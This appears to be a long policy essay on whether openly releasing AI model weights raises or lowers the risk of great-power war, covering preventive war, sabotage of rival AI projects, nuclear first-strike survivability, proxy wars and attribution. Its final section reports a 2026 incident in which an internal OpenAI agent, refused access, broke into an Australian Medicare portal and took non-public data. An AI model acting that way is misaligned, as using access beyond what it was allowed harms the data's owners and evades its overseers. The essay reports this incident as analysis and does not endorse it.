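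In a crisis, governments seldom know how fast a rival is advancing. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that this uncertainty is more dangerous than the shift in power itself. If rivals could see a state arming, they could threaten to attack, and the state would usually decide that arming was not worth the risk. But if it could arm in secret, it might be tempted to finish a weapon before they found out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on weak evidence. Their example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme.

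Publishing a model reveals that it exists, so no state has to start a war to find out. But open release also weakens the argument that threats can keep the peace by deterring states from growing stronger. Such threats work only if the threatened state can choose not to grow stronger. If a Californian or Chinese company publishes a model that strengthens Russia, threatening Russia would not have prevented the release, because Russia did not make that decision.

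*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) studies a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme but cannot tell exactly how close it is to succeeding. Without an agreement, the state waits until the rival seems about to succeed, and then attacks. Sometimes it waits too long and the rival surprises it with a bomb. At other times it attacks a programme that was not close to succeeding.

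An AI project would be harder to watch in some ways. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its owner is training there. Each published model gives outsiders a minimum estimate of what its developer could do some months earlier, but a watching state mostly wants to know about unpublished models. A company that regularly publishes its models might even cause more alarm when it stops, because rivals would wonder what it had found. It could have stopped for an innocent reason, such as a safety problem or a wish to make more money.

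### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack a rival's AI project rather than the rival itself. They argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A rival that builds a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Either way, other states have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so each should hesitate to build one. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

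They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state starts by spying on the project. It then secretly spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often, and after that openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. If this does not work, it can bomb them, and the step after that is a wider conflict. They consider the threat credible because nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

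MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state threatens to attack preventively rather than to retaliate. If the threat fails, the state has to start a conflict or back down. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that rivals agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that no state bombs a centre that only runs a chatbot.

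Critics, including researchers at the think tank RAND, doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but rivals may disagree about when an AI project has become intolerable, and may not notice when it does. A covert attack might delay the project by only a few weeks, while a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war. These objections seem to me stronger against bombing than against cyber sabotage, which states already carry out against each other.

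Sabotage is tempting because it seems much less damaging to the attacker than war. Suppose a state would lose 20 on the scale used earlier in a nuclear war, and it thinks a covert attack has a 2% chance of leading to one. The expected loss is only 0.4. A leader who would never start a war might accept that risk, and perhaps accept it again the following year. At 2% each time, ten such attacks would carry an 18% chance of war.

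If a project reliably and openly released every model it finished, its rivals would have less reason to wreck it, since they would be destroying something they were about to get free. Hendrycks and colleagues give this advantage little attention. They reject a "hands-off" policy that includes publishing advanced American weights as neither credible nor coherent, largely because of what hostile states and terrorists could do with them.

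But release removes only the fear of domination. A rival that expects a project to lose control of its AI would still want to stop the project, and a plan to publish the weights would hardly make that rival feel safer. Threats of sabotage are also directed at a few large projects. If published weights helped more countries develop dangerous systems, each power would have more projects to watch and more possible reasons to attack.

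### The trap in racing for a decisive lead

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two claims often made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They then argue that the race would defeat its own purpose. If an American project threatened to make Chinese or Russian nuclear forces useless, those governments would have good reason to attack it before it was finished. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping to keep the war limited too.

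The risk of theft makes the project's position worse. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace and the United States gains no decisive lead, but if security prevents theft, China loses that way of keeping pace and has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It could hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity. Or its rivals could believe that they might win, in which case the race would be dangerously close.

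An advocate of release could use this argument to claim that publishing the weights removes rivals' reason to attack, since they could keep pace without stealing anything. A government also wouldn't spend a fortune on a race if it had to give away the result. But because release would give away any advantage, a government that believed its project was about to produce a decisive one would be very unlikely to let anyone publish the weights.

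*The Manhattan Trap* also helps to show why release is unnecessary if AI improves gradually. A decisive lead requires very sudden improvement. If progress is gradual, Katzke and Futerman expect other states to keep up through their own projects and by adopting the technology, as happened in the industrial revolution. No power would then get far enough ahead to make preventive war attractive, so there would be little motive for release to remove.

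Their preferred solution is for states to agree not to build superintelligence and to check that the others comply. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On those figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

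The figures are invented and make trust look rather easy. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50% sure of its rival. Leaders who expect a decisive military advantage may well value it that highly. Published weights would do little to reassure them about the model a rival is training now.

### Whether equal powers fight less

People who expect release to prevent war generally assume that states are more peaceful when they are equally powerful. Political scientists have disagreed about this for decades. In the traditional theory of the balance of power, equality makes rival states cautious because neither can be confident of winning. In the 1950s, A. F. K. Organski argued instead that a clear hierarchy keeps the peace, because the weaker state knows it would lose and the stronger one can usually get what it wants without fighting. He thought the danger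 of war was greatest when a dissatisfied challenger caught up with the stronger state.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this on the leading powers from 1860 to 1975. They found that major wars occurred only when two rivals were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and that about half of such periods led to war. This fits the bargaining model well, but the evidence comes from a handful of wars, and much of it from the two world wars. Stuart Bremer's study of all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 also found that war was less likely when one side was overwhelmingly stronger, but whether the two states were neighbours mattered much more.

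Earlier work by J. David Singer, Bremer and another colleague found a less consistent pattern. In the nineteenth century, war among major powers was less common when strength was more evenly spread, but in the twentieth century the reverse was true. This difference is hard to interpret because there were so few great powers and so many other things changed. None of these studies covers a technology that states could copy overnight.

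Theory does not clearly favour equality either. In Fearon's later work on arms races, two equal states may build up their forces until a sudden attempt to pull ahead would no longer make an attack worthwhile, after which they are stable. But they may instead fight at the start because they expect the build-up to cost too much. Peace is more likely if military technology favours defence and if neither state is eager to expand. A race between unequal states can also end in war or peace.

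Some evidence also suggests that making a country stronger does less to prevent war than people hope. The economists Efraim Benmelech and João Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence. They studied spending rather than AI, but their result gives a board reason to be wary of claims that arming the weaker side with a new model would greatly reduce the risk of war.

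The evidence slightly favours a clear and stable imbalance of power over equality, but it is weaker than either camp admits. It gives more reason to worry about rapid change than about inequality. A release that narrows the gap between two powers both moves them toward equality and changes their relative strength, so it may take them through the period that Organski thought most dangerous.

### Why a smaller lead may be less steady

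A release that reduces the leader's advantage may not make the situation calmer, because the motive for preventive war depends on how far a state expects the balance to move against it. In the bargaining example, a state with an even chance of winning has this motive if it expects a large fall in that chance, while a state with a 20% chance has none if it expects no change. A small lead can also change hands more easily than a large one.

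Suppose two equal powers are each training a new AI model. The one with the better model will have a 70% chance of winning a later war, and the other will have 30%, but neither knows yet which it will be. With the same stakes as before and a war cost of 0.5, peace is worth 5 to each of them and war is worth 4.5, so both wait. Then one side's spies report that the other's model is much better. Peace is now worth only 3.2 to the side that has fallen behind, less than the 4.5 it can expect from fighting before its rival can use the new model. The two powers were equal until then, and both may have had the same published model all along.

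Nick Bostrom expected openness to create close races of this kind. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is mainly about publishing source code and research, but much of its argument also applies to weights. If every developer has the same algorithms, only chips and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. The leader would then risk losing its lead if it paused for, say, six months of safety work, much as Hoffman feared, or if it accepted a safe system that ran a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one.

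Bostrom was worried about losing control of AI, but a close race would also give a government less time to negotiate or to check a report about its rival. A state that is only a month ahead may feel that it has to act on an alarming report that it could have spent a month checking if it were two years ahead.

He did see advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which was the hope behind OpenAI. Developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose the race also have less reason to put speed before safety, and find it easier to cooperate. But he thought a world with many powerful actors might be unable to coordinate, which would be disastrous if some future technology made attack much easier than defence. He judged that the political effects of a closer race would, on balance, increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Openness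 about plans, goals and safety methods seemed much more attractive to him than openness about code, because it builds trust without giving competitors as much technical help.

Bostrom also identified the greatest weakness in using release to prevent preventive war, which is that the developer can reverse the policy. A developer might plan to publish its work while AI is fairly harmless and stop when it becomes dangerous. That would avoid some of the risks, but it would not credibly commit the developer to sharing advanced AI. Rivals could not be sure that it would keep publishing once it had something worth monopolising, which is when they would most need reassurance.

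Even a developer that intended to keep publishing could not promise that its government would let it. The US government could probably use export controls to block the publication of a decisive model, as it used them to take Anthropic's models offline, and officials in Beijing would be foolish to assume that it wouldn't.

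## Whether nuclear forces would still survive a first strike

As long as two nuclear powers can both retaliate after a first strike, neither has much reason to start a preventive war over AI. That would no longer hold if AI helped one of them find the other's weapons, cut those weapons off from their commanders, or shoot down the few missiles that survived the strike.

### What an attacker would have to do

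*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming attack realistic. In the same attack, the attacker would have to stop the victim from launching its missiles on warning, before the first warheads landed, destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, and intercept whatever the victim still managed to fire. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use nuclear weapons, which no government has done since 1945.

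Pimpale thinks expense rather than physics has kept such an attack out of reach, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to design and build. The evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% or 22% on administration and sales. Most of this is office work that AI might do. But even if AI did all of it for free, the companies would still have to pay the other 31% to 51%, so their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall requires parts and manufacturing to become much cheaper too. Pimpale expects this because research and testing account for much of the price of parts. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.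 Savings on this scale are plausible for specialised electronics, but less so for metal and fuel.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are more sceptical. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in 2026, they accept that AI could improve every part of a first strike, but doubt that it could make the whole attack reliable. The victim would respond to each improvement, and the attacker's leaders would have to risk their own cities on a plan they could never rehearse against the victim's real submarines and networks.

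### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves, so hunters rely mostly on sound. But the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

AI might find submarines by combining faint clues that people would miss. Winter-Levy described a system that merges data from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense the disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar images of the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that scan the top 200 metres of the sea with lasers, and underwater drones to follow each submarine the satellites find.

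Better software cannot remove the physical limits of these methods. In very clear ocean, a laser pulse might lose half its strength every 20 metres, so a pulse that went down 200 metres and back would return with about a millionth of its strength. In murky coastal water it might lose half every 5 metres, and practically nothing would return. A magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector must be a thousand times as sensitive to work at ten times the range.

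A detector's range matters because the ocean is so big. Covering 30 million square miles would take nearly ten million detectors with a range of one mile, or nearly 100,000 with a range of ten miles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that underwater drones could provide such coverage without better batteries and smaller electronics. The drones also have trouble sending messages through water. A navy could instead watch the narrow passages that some submarines have to use, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but Horowitz thinks even this would take very many sensors.

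A state can also protect its submarines by jamming the sensors, placing decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keeping the submarines near home, where its own navy can defend them. Russia and China generally keep theirs near home. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

The Cold War is a reason not to be too confident that nuclear forces would survive a first strike. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The US never came close to being able to destroy the whole fleet at once, but AI might again make a country's submarines easier to track for a time.

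In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that the next decade brings a century of normal progress. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. AI has shown some promise in searching for new superconductors, which could make magnetic detectors more sensitive, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough. Faster science could also make submarines quieter, though a navy can replace its sensors much sooner than its hulls.

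### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges or camouflage nets. AI seems better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on.

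Finding a launcher is useful only if the attacker can hit it before it moves. Suppose it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. If analysts take 30 minutes to spot it and a missile takes another 30 to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks to about 3,000 square kilometres, which is still larger than Luxembourg.

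AI would not make the missile fly faster, but the attacker could shorten the flight by firing from a submarine closer to the target. Pimpale says that a missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. With one more minute for analysis, the launcher could have moved anywhere within an area of about 380 square kilometres, and roads would restrict it further. But the attacker would have to find and hit every launcher at the same time, while the owner was trying to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

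Many of the countermeasures are cheap. The owner can hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks or make the real ones drive faster. Doubling their speed would quadruple the area the attacker has to hit. In a crisis, the owner could also shoot down satellites, though that would be a serious provocation.

Pimpale suggests that very accurate missiles with small warheads might limit the deaths from a disarming attack to tens of thousands, which would make leaders more willing to order one. This may be possible against silos, whose positions are known. An attacker who had to bombard hundreds of square kilometres to hit each missile-carrying truck would need many more warheads and kill far more people.

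### The chance that nothing survives

If an attacker has a probability *q* of destroying each of *n* targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *q*ⁿ. The table gives this chance for fleets of six and twelve submarines and for a combined force of 60 submarines and launchers.

| Chance of destroying each target | 6 targets | 12 targets | 60 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
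| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 55% |

An attacker with a 50% chance of destroying each of six submarines would destroy all six only about once in 64 attempts. With a 90% chance against each, it would succeed slightly more than half the time. To be 99% sure of destroying all six, it would need about a 99.8% chance against each. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

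Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even a 95% effective strike would not bring dominance, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them. Such a strike against 300 warheads would leave 15. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic theorists agree this is far too many. But American policy has long included "damage limitation", which is based on the assumption that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Leaders who believed this might launch or threaten a first strike they knew would be imperfect.

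Like the earlier calculation for warheads, the table assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that a new sensor has a 50% chance of finding every submarine of a certain design, and otherwise finds none. Each submarine still has a 50% chance of surviving, but the chance of losing all six is now 50% rather than 1.6%. The submarines could also be lost together if they all used the same faulty software or followed patrol patterns that a rival's model had learned to predict. Britain is even more exposed because it has only four missile submarines and usually keeps just one on patrol.

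A disabled command network is a more general shared failure. If the attacker has a probability *s* of cutting every submarine off from the order to fire, the chance of no retaliation becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ. With *s* at 30% and *q* at 50%, an attacker facing six submarines has a 31% chance of escaping retaliation. Doubling the fleet to twelve reduces that only to 30%. The victim would do much better to spend the money on another way of sending the order.

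### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites, command posts and communication links. Even an attack that only delayed the order to retaliate might give the attacker time to destroy more launchers. Pimpale doubts anyone could hack the early-warning systems outright, but thinks AI that finds software flaws could confuse or delay them.

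The weapons themselves are harder to reach. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons rely on fairly old technology and are not networked. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a very advanced AI would have no reliable way into systems not connected to outside networks. The Stuxnet worm did damage centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably after someone carried it in on a memory stick. An attacker might get into some isolated systems this way but could hardly count on getting into all of them at the right moment.

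The attacker would probably also need access to the network long before the attack, and the victim might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a war. The same risk would keep the attacker from testing its malware on the real network. It could use a simulation, but that would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of one of its rival's most secret systems.

Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure its forces would retaliate even if its commanders were dead, though accounts differ on how automatic it was. Arrangements like these reduce *s*, as do command bunkers 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct nuclear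 hit.

Neither side can be sure whether a cyberattack on the defender's command networks would work. This uncertainty discourages a first strike, but it may also lead the defender to take dangerous precautions. Goldstein and Salib suggest that worried governments might allow more officers to order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly tells them not to. Such steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

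Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take greater risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. An open release would give such states better software for doing so. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a human in control of launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to that promise.

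### Missile defence

A defence against a full Russian attack would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The same survival calculation applies to missile defence. If a defence stops each warhead 96% of the time, independently, it has only a 1.7% chance of stopping all of a hundred warheads. If a first strike leaves the victim with ten, the chance of stopping them all rises to 66%. A defence that would be almost useless against a full attack could therefore be quite useful to a state that struck first, which is why its rivals would worry about it.

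In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the state building missiles can easily outpace the state building defences. The defender would win that race if an interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall that Pimpale thinks possible would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the missile's owner could add decoys that cost much less than either. Interceptors in orbit also keep moving, so most would be too far from any particular launch to stop it.

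AI could help missile defences distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need good data about the rival's decoys, which the rival would try to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy points out that a rival could even stage misleading missile tests to spoil the data. A state whose missiles could no longer get through might also find another way to deliver its weapons. Russia, for example, is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which it claims can travel thousands of miles.

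### AI as a tool for hiding

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help the side hiding weapons at least as much as the side searching for them, whereas most of these arguments focus on how it helps the searcher. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes his view that AI could improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine". A state could use AI to design better decoys, choose less predictable routes for its launchers or feed a rival's sensors convincing false signals.

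Geist's argument has some logical support. If a truck is equally likely to be in any of ten tunnels and gives no sign of which, a superintelligence has the same one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly as anyone else. Weisiger similarly argues that in war, opponents learn to be unpredictable and even a perfect intelligence would often lose. The Carter administration planned to protect 200 missiles through this kind of uncertainty by moving them among 4,600 shelters, but Reagan cancelled the plan.

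In practice, a truck usually leaves tracks, gives off heat and needs guards and fuel. AI is good at noticing such signs, so a convincing decoy has to imitate all of them. Geist argues that some of the searcher's problems may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute, but Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that much depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt. The most dangerous advance may be one that needs no new hardware. A rival can see a network of new radar satellites going up and has years to respond, but it may not notice that a model has suddenly become much better at analysing pictures the other side already had.

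### What a release changes

Releasing a model doesn't give a country radar satellites, submarines or chips, so most published models would make little difference to whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A release would matter more if the model greatly sped up military engineering, analysed satellite images much better than existing systems, or found flaws in well-defended networks.

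Such a release could protect a state's ability to retaliate. Pimpale's argument assumes that the leader's costs fall while its rival's stay the same. If both used the same model and their costs fell tenfold, a missile would cost $100,000 and an interceptor $1 million, so the state building missiles would keep the same advantage. The state with more chips would probably still save more, but its rival's costs would fall too.

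Open release might also help with arms control. Pimpale thinks the leader in AI would have no reason to sign a treaty limiting satellites and interceptors that benefited only its rival. If both countries could build these systems cheaply, both might want limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences in 1972, when each worried about what the other could build.

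Published weights also help a state hide its forces from any model built on them. Engineers can test thousands of decoys and camouflage patterns against a copy of the model and keep the ones that fool it. Some of these will probably still work if a rival's army has adapted the same model to search for launchers. They may fail against a private model built differently, which is a reason for armed forces not to rely on published ones.

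On the other hand, hiders may need the release less than searchers do. A state needs good AI to search a continent's worth of satellite images every hour, but it can hang nets over a road without advanced AI. Some countermeasures are also slower than hanging nets. If a released model suddenly made searching much better, each power could start using it within weeks, but might need years to build more launchers and decades to replace its submarines. Both powers could be vulnerable in the meantime.

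### When both sides can find the other's weapons

Equal capabilities can produce the mutual fear of a first strike that Schelling described, so they do not bring stability by themselves.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first. If the rival's forces are secure, the state would still lose 90 to retaliation after striking first, so it would do better to wait unless it thought the chance that the rival was about to attack was above 90%. But if a new AI model lets the state destroy most of the rival's weapons, it might lose only 10 to retaliation. It would then have a reason to strike if it thought the chance of an attack was above 10%, and an ambiguous report or a false alarm might be enough to convince it of that.

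If only the leader has this capability, only its threshold is lower. The leader has little reason to expect a first strike from a rival that could not disarm it, although the leader might still attack for other reasons or use its advantage to make demands. A release that gives the rival the same capability makes such demands less credible, but it also lowers the rival's threshold to 10%. Each side then knows that the other might attack out of fear.

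| | Only the leader has the model | Both have the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding improves faster than finding | The leader's forces become safer, and the rival can probably protect its own by simpler means | Both sides' forces become safer, and neither gains much by striking first |
| Finding improves faster than hiding | The leader may be able to disarm its rival or threaten to, and the rival has reason to act early | Each may be able to disarm the other, and both have reason to strike first |

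The deterrence claim is therefore strongest if methods of hiding nuclear forces improve faster than methods of finding them. A release would then spread better decoys, safer networks and cheaper ways to retaliate, though the weaker side might have managed reasonably well without it. If methods of finding forces improve faster, a release would relieve the weaker side's fear of domination but make a crisis between the two sides much more dangerous. The added danger could easily outweigh the relief, because both governments would have a reason to attack quickly.

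Having the same model would not make the two sides equally vulnerable, because they base their nuclear weapons differently. A system that could find truck-mounted nuclear missiles would threaten Russia and China but not the United States, which has none. One that could find submarines would threaten Britain most, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

For now, hiding seems likely to stay ahead of detection at sea. It is less clear whether mobile launchers would survive, and least clear for command networks, where both the attacks and the defences are secret. Governments' beliefs may also matter before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Horowitz warns that people often trust new technologies too much for a time, and that leaders who overrate AI surveillance may take more risks in a crisis. Pimpale expects rivals who fear a disarming strike to build more weapons and rely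 more on launching them at the first warning, even if the satellites and interceptors they fear are years from completion.

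## How release affects crises that involve other countries and groups

Great powers with secure nuclear forces have strong reasons not to attack each other deliberately. But a smaller country or an armed group can still start a crisis that pulls great powers into a war none of them planned. These smaller countries and groups also gain the most from an open release.

The harm a small group could do with a model is only loosely related to the danger of great-power war, though opponents of open release often move straight from one to the other. In September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and Russia supported the American invasion of Afghanistan that followed. In June 1914 a 19-year-old with a pistol killed two people in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and within six weeks of the killings most of Europe's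 great powers were at war.

If terrorists used a released model to help them kill thousands of people with a pathogen, that would be reason enough to regret the release. The attack would make great-power war more likely only if the country attacked blamed a great power, or if great powers took opposite sides in the aftermath.

### How a small crisis becomes a large war

In a proxy war, great powers arm and advise opposite sides in somebody else's conflict. Their own forces may then clash by accident, or one of them may step in to save its side from defeat, as China did in the Korean War.

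Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between great powers that a third party sets off, for instance by exploding a bomb that each of them blames on the other. The third party may intend the war, or may fail to foresee whom the victim will blame.

A crisis can also escalate faster than leaders can control it. Officers, allies or automated systems act on how the situation appears before leaders have understood it, and each side responds to the other's last move without having decided to go to war.

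### A model of escalation from smaller wars

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger from smaller wars into four factors:

*Risk of great-power war = conflict rate × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)*

The conflict rate is the number of smaller wars. Involvement is the share of those wars in which great powers back opposite sides. Escalation is the share of these opposed-backing wars that bring the great powers close to fighting each other, and de-escalation is the share of the resulting crises that they calm.

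Kempkey and colleagues give no values for the factors, so the values here are invented. If there are 60 wars, great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 2% of those bring the powers to the brink of war each year, and de-escalation fails 10% of the time, the risk of great-power war is 60 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.012, or 1.2% a year. The figure of 60 wars is close to the 61 conflicts involving states that researchers counted in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

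| Invented case | Wars | Involvement | Escalation | De-escalation | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60 | 10% | 2% | 90% | 1.2% |
| De-escalation works less often | 60 | 10% | 2% | 80% | 2.4% |
| A tenth more wars, involvement and escalation | 66 | 11% | 2.2% | 90% | 1.6% |
| The same, with slightly worse de-escalation | 66 | 11% | 2.2% | 85% | 2.4% |
| Twice the involvement, half the escalation | 60 | 20% | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |

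If the share of crises that are successfully de-escalated fell from 90% to 80%, the failure rate would double from 10% to 20%, and so would the risk of war. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one great-power war would rise from 45% to 70%. A release that made crises slightly harder to de-escalate could therefore matter more than one that caused a few extra wars.

The last row of the table illustrates one of Kempkey and colleagues' counterarguments. States use proxies partly to avoid fighting each other openly, so greater involvement may come with less escalation. Russia pursued its aims in eastern Ukraine through proxies from 2014 to 2022, and the sharp escalation with NATO came only when it dropped them and invaded openly.

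The other main counterargument is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high throughout and that the two sides managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems gave 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In 41% of 58 cases where a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, the commitment failed to prevent the adversary from escalating.

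The record is too short to decide between these views. If the risk of war were a constant 1.2% a year, the chance of 44 years without one would be 59%, and at 2.4% a year it would still be 34%. Kempkey and colleagues also reach zero by counting only war between the two superpowers. If China was a great power in 1950, the Korean War was a proxy war that became a great-power war.

Kempkey and colleagues worry that the old means of calming crises may not work as well with AI. Leaders in the Cold War usually had hours to decide, direct lines to each other, and some distance from what their proxies did. An autonomous drone in a proxy war might hit a great power's ship by mistake, and faked recordings could make it harder for leaders to find out what had happened. But AI could also improve early warning and help leaders communicate.

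They think it "somewhat likely" that proxy wars will make great-power war more probable as AI advances. They are more confident about the direction of this effect than about its size, which they say may be small. Their view assumes that smaller states and groups obtain capable AI, and they name open-weight release as one way this could happen.

### What a download adds to a proxy war

Most of the military AI now spreading from one war to another does not come from published frontier models. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets, and a Ukrainian system that scans drone video identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade lessons from the war in Ukraine, along with parts and designs. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but such groups had so far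 acquired human skill rather than AI knowledge.

Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They leave open whether this makes great-power war more likely. Technology that favours defenders should discourage war, and in Ukraine cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed tank attacks.

A proxy can also get AI from its patron, whether or not it is openly released. Groups with no patron therefore gain the most from a release, but their wars are the least likely to have great powers on opposite sides. So a release probably adds only a little to the danger from proxy wars, mainly by helping groups carry out cyberattacks and fake evidence, which require no factory or weapons shipment. It adds more to the danger that the victim of an attack will blame the wrong country.

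### Who gets the blame

Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to respond, was already hard before AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had coached them. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

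When only a few states can carry out a certain kind of attack, the type of attack is evidence of who did it. Suppose a government expects such an attack from its rival once in ten years, and from everyone else combined once in a hundred years. When an attack comes, there is a 91% chance that the rival did it. If a released model raises the combined rate for everyone else to once in ten years, that chance falls to 50%.

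A government that kept assuming its rival was guilty would then falsely accuse the rival about once a decade instead of once a century. If the government knew about the change, it would wait for better evidence before responding. Waiting would make a catalytic war less likely, but the rival could attack with less fear of punishment because there would be more suspects. Release makes attribution harder in both cases, but it leads to a mistaken war only if leaders fail to adjust or feel they cannot wait.

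### The breach of an Australian government portal

A 2026 incident shows how much a victim may depend on the developer. An internal OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. The portal had refused it access, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said, as reported in Jose and Thomas (2026), *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

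Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. By 12 August OpenAI had found the intrusion while reviewing billions of its agents' past runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, it emailed the Australian agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

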